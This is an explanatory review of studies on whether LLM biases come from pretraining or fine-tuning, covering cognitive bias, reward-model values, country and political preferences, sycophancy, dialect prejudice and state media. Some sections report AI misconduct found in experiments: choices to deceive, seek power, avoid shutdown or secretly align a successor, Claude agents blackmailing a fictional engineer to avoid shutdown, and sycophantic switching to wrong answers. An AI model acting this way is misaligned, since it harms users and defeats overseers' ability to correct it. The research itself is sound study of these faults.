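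Training also involves chance, because the order of the examples and some starting values are random. Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each combination three times with different random seeds, producing twelve models. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement like those psychologists find in people. In a test for anchoring, for example, the model must choose what percentage of a resource to allocate. In a second version, the researchers first ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

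They chose OLMo and T5 because the original fine-tuned versions had opposite biases in some tests. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. On valid arguments, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones.

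Neither base model had shown this bias before fine-tuning. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, and neither score was significantly different from zero. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a latent bias that pretraining creates and instruction tuning reveals. That fits the evidence, though a base model that is bad at following instructions may also score near zero because its answers are haphazard. In either case, the bias appeared during fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the base model.

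To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. They then sorted the models into two groups, either by base or by instruction data, and calculated how well each sorting fitted. For a single model, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other models in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for the whole sorting is the average over all the models. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that models are hardly any closer to their own group than to the other.

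Sorting the models by base gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the result for the base was statistically significant. A finer analysis, which used scores for individual scenarios, gave 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the instruction data, both significant. A standard clustering algorithm, given the finer data but no information about how the models were trained, split them into two groups that matched their bases with two exceptions.

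However, 0.104 is weak clustering in absolute terms. Two models with the same base were, on average, 1.18 apart, against 1.33 for two models with different bases, so sharing a base brought models about 11 per cent closer. Sharing instruction data brought them about 4 per cent closer. Chance accounts for some of the remaining distance. Even when Itzhak and colleagues retrained a base model on its original instruction data and averaged the three runs, the scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) or 0.59 (T5) with those of the published version. The base mattered more than the instruction data in this experiment, but it fell far short of determining how biased each model would be.

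OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so the experiment cannot show which part of pretraining was responsible. To save money, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both choices may have helped preserve the base model's influence. Their second comparison partly addresses this concern, because it used versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, and these also grouped by base model. But the two comparisons cover only four base models, all small and now old, and the twelve models in the main experiment had no preference training.

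### Base models and the values of reward models

A base model supplies the starting probabilities in the drift-penalty formula, but it can also influence a chatbot through a reward model built on it. Christian and colleagues studied this second route in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score a long list of possible answers. They interpreted the rankings using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual achievement ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed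 when the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, as it should if the models differ in what they reward.

The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both kinds of model favored communion words over agency words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. When the models scored every word in their vocabularies, the ten highest-scoring answers of a Llama-based model included, on average, between three and four communion words and two or three agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama version gave them to variations of "Freedom".

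Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. They found it in the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma gave to agency and communion words, both after instruction tuning and in the purely pretrained versions. To compare larger models they gave each word a score:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability of the word in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. The first factor keeps the comparison to words that at least one model might actually use. If a word's probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent, it scores about 0.35. If it rises from one in a million to four in a million, the ratio is the same but the score is almost zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with the size of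 the models.

Differences in how developers trained the ten reward models could still explain these results, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs for both. The gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and was still there at the end.

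More data reduced the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, which largely disappeared with about 100,000 preference pairs. That number is not a general threshold, though. When Christian and colleagues added a third base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the resulting model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its lead did not shrink during training, and the largest dataset did not close the gap. A separate family of reward models, trained by other developers, still differed by base after more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

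A preference for "freedom" over "love" is hardly a fault, and one-word answers are very different from conversation. The experiments also tested only reward models, so they do not measure how much of the difference would reach a chatbot's users. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed language models themselves through preference training and also found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

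### Changing only what the model reads about AI

Llama and Gemma differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what caused the difference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, dealt with this by pretraining four base models themselves and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

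The researchers tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it more likely to behave that way. They used 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must either give the successor the goals their developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The second action is the "misaligned" one. In other scenarios, the misaligned action involves deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came mostly from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

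All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then with preference training on roughly 270,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice. The last column is for fine-tuned models with a system prompt that described them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The bottom two rows are extra versions trained on the synthetic text only in a short final stage of about 1 billion tokens.

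| Pretraining text about AI | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | Fine-tuned model, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Positive text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Negative text added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Positive text added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

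Adding positive text cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and after fine-tuning its rate was still 25 percentage points below the baseline's. Fine-tuning did surprisingly little for the baseline. Its rate fell to 34 per cent, but much of that fall came from the wording of the system prompt, because the rate was 41 per cent when the prompt read only "You are an AI assistant". Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their fine-tuning data mainly covered misuse, such as harmful requests from users, rather than AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Like the image classifiers, the models kept behaviours that the fine-tuning data did not address.

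The model with negative text throughout is harder to explain. It started out worse than the baseline on the article scenarios, at 51 per cent, and finished better, at 21 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may learn to recognise it more clearly, which makes it easier for fine-tuning to suppress. If so, timing matters, because the model that got negative text only at the end finished worse than the baseline, at 43 per cent. It is also unclear why the model with negative text throughout had already become less misaligned during the last tenth of its base training, when the rate of negative text had not changed. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

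This result complicates the idea of inheritance, because the pretraining text clearly affected the fine-tuned model, but in the opposite direction from the base model. Someone who tested only the two base models would have wrongly predicted which would do better after fine-tuning.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the success of the positive text. For each article scenario, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. The low rate on textbook scenarios shows that the model did more than memorise answers, but those scenarios dealt with the same sorts of risk. More general positive text worked much less well. In one version, the researchers used old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and found little benefit. They also gave the models personality tests and found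 that fine-tuning removed most of the differences that pretraining had created.

Models can also have a low rate without the extra text. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size from another developer. With the same system prompt, the two models made the misaligned choice 8 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. Their pretraining and fine-tuning both differed from those of the four experimental models, so it is impossible to say which was responsible for the low rates.

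### What the designs establish about cause

If two base models behave differently after identical fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data cannot account for the difference. Separate studies by Itzhak, Christian, Tice and their colleagues found such differences using very different measures of behaviour. Together they make a strong case that the choice of base model can change how a fine-tuned model behaves. Steed and colleagues' main objection, that the same cultural biases appear in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, does not apply when every model has the same fine-tuning data.

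These experiments show less about which part of the base model matters. Itzhak and colleagues swapped whole models, including their architectures, vocabularies and training methods. Christian and colleagues did too, and they started from versions that Meta and Google had already fine-tuned, though the purely pretrained versions had the same leanings. Of the three groups, only Tice and colleagues changed just the text. Other researchers have since done the same with Chinese news. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence of the three that the content of the pretraining text is itself a cause, but it tested one unusual trait and used a large amount of text written for the purpose.

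The experiments also cannot give a general figure for how much of a chatbot's bias comes from its base, because any such figure depends on which bases and instruction datasets the researchers chose to compare. The base would have seemed to explain nearly all of the difference in bias if Itzhak and colleagues had used two almost identical instruction datasets, and very little if they had used two almost identical bases. Similarly, genes account for a larger share of the differences in height in a population whose members all eat equally well.

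Perhaps most important, none of the three teams tried to remove the trait it was measuring. They did not design the instruction data to reduce cognitive biases or select the preference pairs to balance agency and communion, and the safety examples mostly dealt with other subjects. The experiments therefore show what remains after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky's results with pictures suggest that deliberate correction can reduce a bias much further, if the developer knows about the bias and has suitable data.

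### From small open models to ChatGPT

These researchers trained models with between 2 billion and 11 billion parameters and fine-tuned them much less than current chatbots. They did not use reinforcement learning for reasoning, an omission that Tice and colleagues list among the limits of their work. More fine-tuning would probably weaken the base model's influence, especially for faults that OpenAI has noticed and trained against.

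Greater size may have the opposite effect. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew as the Llama and Gemma models got larger, and Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with more parameters and more data. ChatGPT's models differ from the experimental ones in both respects, so nobody can tell from these results whether its base model matters more or less than theirs did.

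A direct test would be expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining GPT-4.5 cost roughly $200 million, so pretraining four versions would cost about $800 million. OpenAI could spend less by training copies of an existing base model on different text in a short final stage and then fine-tuning them all in the same way, as Tice and colleagues did in their extra tests. Outside researchers cannot do this for ChatGPT because they do not have its base model.

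The tests also differ from most of what people ask ChatGPT. They require the model to choose between two actions or answer with a single word, which shows its leanings clearly because it can't qualify its answer. In a long answer, the same leaning might only slightly change the emphasis, or a system prompt or web search might outweigh it.

The findings apply more directly to companies that build assistants from open models. These companies often start from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that Christian and colleagues studied, and many have far fewer than 100,000 preference pairs. If such a company fine-tuned two base models on the same data, the resulting assistants could favour different values even if they did equally well on its benchmarks.

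## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Itzhak, Christian, Tice and their colleagues looked for the base model's influence by comparing different base models. An easier method is to test one model before and after fine-tuning. Many makers of open models publish both versions, so researchers do not have to train anything. If a bias is equally strong in both versions, fine-tuning did not create it. If it appears only after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning is the most likely cause.

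The chief weakness of this design is that the test may miss a bias in the base model. Base models often ignore instructions, so they do badly on questionnaires. Rozado (2025) encountered this problem in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which tested models that are now old. On three political orientation tests, the base models scored close to the centre and the chatbots scored left of it. When Rozado had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, the base models leaned mildly left on three measures: how closely their vocabulary matched that of Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress, the viewpoint of their recommendations, and their tone towards politicians on each side. The chatbots leaned further left on all three.

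Rozado suggests that base models often answer the questionnaires incoherently. Random answers average out near the centre, so a neutral score can come from a model that has no preference or from one that can't answer coherently. The near-zero belief-bias scores of Itzhak and colleagues' base models could likewise reflect either a lack of bias or incoherent answers.

### Preferences between countries

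*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the boldest claim that fine-tuning is the source of a bias. Bladon and Bent tested the base and fine-tuned versions of seven open models, each from a different company and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose which of two countries acted more justifiably in a dispute. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the intrusion deliberate. Bladon and Bent filled in the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries and ran each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

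They did not wait for the model to write an answer. They read off the probabilities it gave to the two options and calculated the log-odds:

log-odds = ln (probability of choosing one country ÷ probability of choosing the other).

Zero means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative numbers mean the same odds against the country.

For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the average log-odds for China were −0.15 in the base model, which is not significantly different from even, and +2.91 in the fine-tuned version, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. This is about a 21-fold increase in the odds. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's pretraining text as mainly Chinese, so the base model's neutrality counts against the idea that a model adopts the loyalties expressed in its training text.

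The other Chinese-made models changed much less:

| Model and maker | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alibaba | −0.15 (1.2 to 1 against China) | +2.91 (18 to 1 for China) |
| Baichuan 2 7B, Baichuan | −0.25 (1.3 to 1 against) | +0.17 (1.2 to 1 for) |
| GLM 4 9B, Zhipu | −1.47 (4.3 to 1 against) | −0.10 (1.1 to 1 against) |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 01.AI | −0.47 (1.6 to 1 against) | −0.72 (2.1 to 1 against) |

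The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, therefore moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. A test that also counted the size of the shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but Qwen's shift was much larger than the others.

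Two of the six are also doubtful. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent, so its apparent preference is based on a tiny part of its output. GLM's base model behaved unlike all the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already been trained on instruction data. Fine-tuning moved it towards China only by removing most of its lean against China. Without these two models, the count is four out of five.

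Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios but based their main results on 31. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and a model with a real preference should reverse its answer. They kept the scenarios in which the answer reversed in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language (English, French or Chinese). This filter removes scenarios in which the wording determines the answer, but it selects them using the answers of the models under study. A looser threshold of 50 per cent kept 75 scenarios and left the directions of the effects unchanged, so the filter is a smaller concern than the number of models. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest.

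Qwen's preference persisted across several checks. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference from +3.09 to +1.37 in one version of the test. With invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and ranked the English-sounding "Bretherland" last, so the preference did not come only from training text about China's actual conduct.

The result held up less well when Qwen wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. The log-odds fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and over 60 answers Qwen chose for and against China almost equally often. With reasoning, the log-odds for Google's Gemma moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. People who ask a chatbot about a border dispute usually get an explanation, so the figure of 18 to 1 is a poor guide to what they would read.

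The paper's title and abstract attribute the bias to post-training, but in their discussion Bladon and Bent concede that they cannot tell whether fine-tuning created the bias or made the test sensitive to one that was already there. They think Qwen's results favour the first explanation, because its base model gave 99.8 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers. That shows the base model could answer in the right format, but a model can do so even when the story has little effect on whether it chooses A or B. Bladon and Bent also do not know which part of fine-tuning mattered, or whether any company intended the result. Training for helpfulness or harmlessness could change how a model responds to different countries as a side effect.

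### Political stances that base models already have

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about domestic politics. The researchers started with the training text, so they needed models whose makers publish it. In a 2026 revision, they used OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose pretraining datasets do not overlap. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used other language models to label them.

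Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning documents had a clear political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in pretraining data and by 4.5 and 6.3 to 1 in OLMo 3's two fine-tuning datasets. For each of eight policy issues, such as social welfare and migration, they then calculated

stance of a dataset = (S − O) / (S + O),

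where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 75 documents support a policy and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

Ceron and colleagues tested the models' stances on the same issues with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, such as a call for free childcare on at least three days a week. They varied the wording and asked repeatedly, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. The stances of OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main pretraining dataset. After instruction tuning, the model's stances had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the instruction data. The average correlation across all pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. Only the correlation for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, was not significant.

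A correlation over eight issues is a rough measure, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for OLMo 3's base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. A bigger problem is that the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, and the fine-tuning datasets all leaned the same way on every issue. OLMo 3's base model would therefore match Falcon2's training text nearly as well as its own. The result is consistent with the idea that models absorb the politics of the web, but it doesn't establish that any particular dataset is the cause. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association.

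These findings conflict with Bladon and Bent's less than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because a correlation does not depend on how large the scores are. Suppose a base model scores 0.1 on expanding welfare and −0.1 on restricting migration, and its fine-tuned version scores 0.8 and −0.8. Their scores follow the same pattern, so they correlate equally well with the training text, although the base model barely has a preference and the fine-tuned model nearly always takes the same side. Bladon and Bent measured the strength of preferences, and would have called the base model neutral and the fine-tuned model biased.

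Pretraining probably sets the direction of a model's lean in party politics, with fine-tuning making that lean stronger or more consistent. Ceron and colleagues found that all versions of OLMo 3 leaned the same way on the issues and differed only in how strongly. The base models and chatbots that Rozado tested differed in much the same way.

Amplification explains Qwen's results less well, because it cannot reverse a preference. Qwen's base model leaned very slightly against China, while its fine-tuned version leaned strongly towards it. Either fine-tuning added the preference or the test missed it in the base model. The two teams tested no models in common, so their results cannot settle the question. Running both tests on OLMo 3 would help, since its developer publishes versions from each stage of training. Bladon and Bent recommend a similar experiment.

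*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that chatbots largely kept their base models' opinions about countries. The study compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two base models from 2023, with chatbots that various developers had built on them. It used 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and measured the probability each model assigned to answers naming each of about 180 countries. The rankings differed between the Llama and Mistral families but hardly changed between a base model and the chatbots built on it. This measure suits base models better than a forced choice because it requires only that they assign probabilities to text. But those probabilities may partly reflect how often a country's name appears in ordinary writing rather than an opinion of it.

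Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind one of the chatbots, Starling. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, yet Starling did not adopt that ranking. They attribute this to the lack of questions about countries in the preference training, which meant the reward model never influenced Starling's answers to them. This could reconcile their results with Qwen's. If Alibaba's fine-tuning data covered international disputes or similar topics, it could have changed a preference that Starling's data did not affect. Bladon and Bent could not check this because the companies do not disclose enough about their fine-tuning.

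### Sycophancy and misleading cues

Fine-tuning is more plausibly to blame for sycophancy. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The simplest cue was a remark from the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Others were an irrelevant fact that pointed to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply in which the model had chosen the wrong option. They counted a switch when a model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cued answer with it.

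One study compared base and fine-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over the whole set of questions, Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times and its fine-tuned version about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 switched between 1 and 4 per cent as often as their fine-tuned versions.

Raw counts can mislead, because a base model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to abandon a correct one. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the model abandoned answers it got right without the cue. This rate rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after instruction tuning, the largest change between any two of the published stages. The rise came before preference training, so it cannot have been produced by a reward for agreeing with the user, the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues analysed. The measurement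 covers only one model's training, but it suggests that example conversations alone can teach a model to defer to whatever the prompt contains.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to overcome the design's main weakness by looking for the tendency inside the base models. They gave each base model the prompts on which its fine-tuned version had or had not switched, and tested whether the base model's internal activity could be used to separate the two groups. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Models may switch more often on harder questions, which would probably produce some separation even without a cue, so the researchers repeated the test with the cues removed. Excluding Qwen, the cues improved separation in the base models by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the fine-tuned models, the corresponding signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance.

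When the user openly suggested an answer, the improvement in the base models averaged 0.17. Pretraining had apparently taught them to register the suggestion, though they seldom acted on it. For the other cues, the improvement was close to zero, which makes it hard to argue that fine-tuning merely uncovered an existing habit.

Qwen 2.5 was again the exception. Its base model switched 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680 for its fine-tuned version. According to Gupta and colleagues, Alibaba used earlier fine-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They cannot test whether this is the reason. If it is, the switching came from earlier fine-tuning, and someone comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that it came from the web.

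Fine-tuning may make models follow bad cues because it teaches them to use everything in the prompt, which is most of what makes an assistant useful. Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such a broad change. But they found that different cues used partly separate patterns of activity inside the models, and that a direction fitted to one kind of cue predicted switching on that cue better than a direction pooled from the others. Their models also answered with a single letter and no reasoning. A small trial with reasoning suggested that the relevant patterns were much weaker and largely different, so the figure of 57.7 per cent is not an estimate for chatbots that reason before they answer.

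### Dialects and languages

Racial prejudice can be hard to detect in a chatbot because fine-tuning discourages open expressions of it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) looked for a covert form by adapting the matched-guise test from psychology, in which people hear the same passage in two accents and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models text in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race, and compared the personality traits and occupations the models assigned to the writers. They found the strongest covert prejudice in models trained on human feedback.

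That could mean that preference training makes the prejudice worse, but the models came ready-made and differed in other ways. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore did the training themselves, starting from the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both released in 2024. For each trait t they calculated

q(t) = average of ln (probability of t after the African American English version ÷ probability of t after the Standard American English version).

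A positive score means the model assigns the trait a higher probability after the African American English version than after the other version, and a score of 0.69 means the probability is about twice as high. A model unaffected by dialect would score zero for every trait.

Llama 3's base model associated both the most favourable and the most unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Three methods of preference training left this pattern nearly unchanged, as did training for three times as long and using different preference data. Opinions about explicitly named racial groups changed more easily. In a separate test, where the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, nearly every model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, though the tweets' subjects may partly explain this.

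Instruction tuning before preference training made the associations even harder to shift. The average change in trait scores was 0.175 without instruction tuning and 0.053 with it. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3, which had far more training than Barnhart and colleagues had the resources to do, came closest to an even pattern across traits. But it associated almost all of them, good and bad, with Standard American English, which the researchers consider a new bias replacing the old one.

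None of the standard preference data in these experiments was designed to correct attitudes to dialect. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness have no reason to prefer one set of hidden associations to another, so the result is what the odds formula predicts. Barnhart and colleagues also translated about 75,000 examples of the preference data into African American English. Training on these translations did not remove the pattern either, although it moved the scores towards that dialect somewhat more than training on a mixture of both dialects did. They trained only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might have had a larger effect. The study is good evidence that routine preference training does not remove this prejudice in models of that size and age, but it does not show that deliberate correction would fail.

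Fine-tuning made models more useful to speakers of all three English dialects tested, but it helped Americans most. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one person gives clues to a secret word and another guesses it. The models read clues from American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English and tried to name the word. After one round of instruction tuning, Mistral's accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models tested, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point before fine-tuning to as much as 17.1 afterwards. Most of that increase came from instruction tuning, and preference training added little.

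The small gap before fine-tuning is not good evidence that the base models treated the dialects equally. Llama named the right word only about 5 per cent of the time and Mistral about 8 per cent, and models that fail nearly every round can't do much worse for one group than another. Pretraining on mostly American text may have left them better at understanding American speakers, but this advantage would appear only after they learned to play the game. The result is the same for an Indian or Nigerian user wherever the gap began, but the remedy might differ. More varied fine-tuning conversations would help if the gap began at that stage, while fixing a gap in the base model's understanding might take much more text.

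Fine-tuning also improved the models' performance in several languages that developers had not targeted. On reading comprehension in nine languages, most of the models' scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. The instruction data for one chatbot, Tülu 2, was 13.1 per cent non-English, largely because it included real conversations that users had shared. On a second test, finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu 2 improved in most languages. Zephyr, another chatbot, whose instruction data was 99.9 per cent English, got significantly worse in six of the nine.

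Every chatbot got worse at Bengali on the second test, by 0.8 to 12.7 per cent. The base models could already do the task, so the decline can reasonably be attributed to fine-tuning. Tülu 2's fine-tuning data had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. Fine-tuning was more likely to help Korean speakers using Tülu 2, because its data included more than 23,000 Korean examples.

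Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before fine-tuning, every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards the order reversed. Agreement with Germans and Australians rose about as much as agreement with Americans. The early agreement with Nigerians may mean little, because a base model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will most closely match whichever country's respondents are most divided. All the chatbots moved towards American opinion, including those whose preference data came from GPT-4 instead of human raters.

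### When alignment training generalises

Most of these studies tested small models on faults that their developers had not tried to fix, but Anthropic has reported on one that it tried to fix in its commercial models. In tests from 2025, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: fine-tuning had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had not covered this kind of situation and the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

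They now think the last explanation is largely right. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model use tools. They theorize that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had affected only the Claude character and not the model as a whole.

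Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the average rate of misconduct in three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with less than a twenty-eighth of that text by using conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, although nothing in the conversations resembled the tests.

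Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead if the tests cover only cases like those used in training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model would fall back on. They trained it further on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, in the same form as pretraining text. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had found little benefit from training on old novels edited to include a loyal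 AI companion. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they described how the AI reached its decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features matter.

Their account of the cause is plausible but not proved. A remedy aimed at pretraining can work even if the fault began elsewhere, and they ruled out the other explanations mainly because misconduct fell rather than rose during reinforcement learning. A related experiment strengthens the case that earlier text matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used.

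Some fixes made by fine-tuning carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise fine-tuning methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these faults, so the agents could tell whether a method was working. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

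## State media: one bias followed from training data to answers

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show when a bias appears, but not which texts it came from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to try to trace one bias from the instructions the Chinese government gives newspapers, through training data, to the answers of ChatGPT and Claude.

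Waight and colleagues chose China partly because its control of the news can be traced. Central government bodies send scripts to newspapers, and the same wording then appears in many of them. An earlier project identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that party and commercial newspapers had probably printed on such orders. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both collections "state-coordinated media".

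### Official wording in the training data

Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the first study searched CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. Waight and colleagues compared these with the state-coordinated articles by counting sequences of five words:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence i appears in the two documents. If each document contains 100 different sequences, once each, and they have 20 in common, the similarity is 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 per cent of them and the other in 95 per cent.

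About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents. The same method matched only 0.13 per cent to Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

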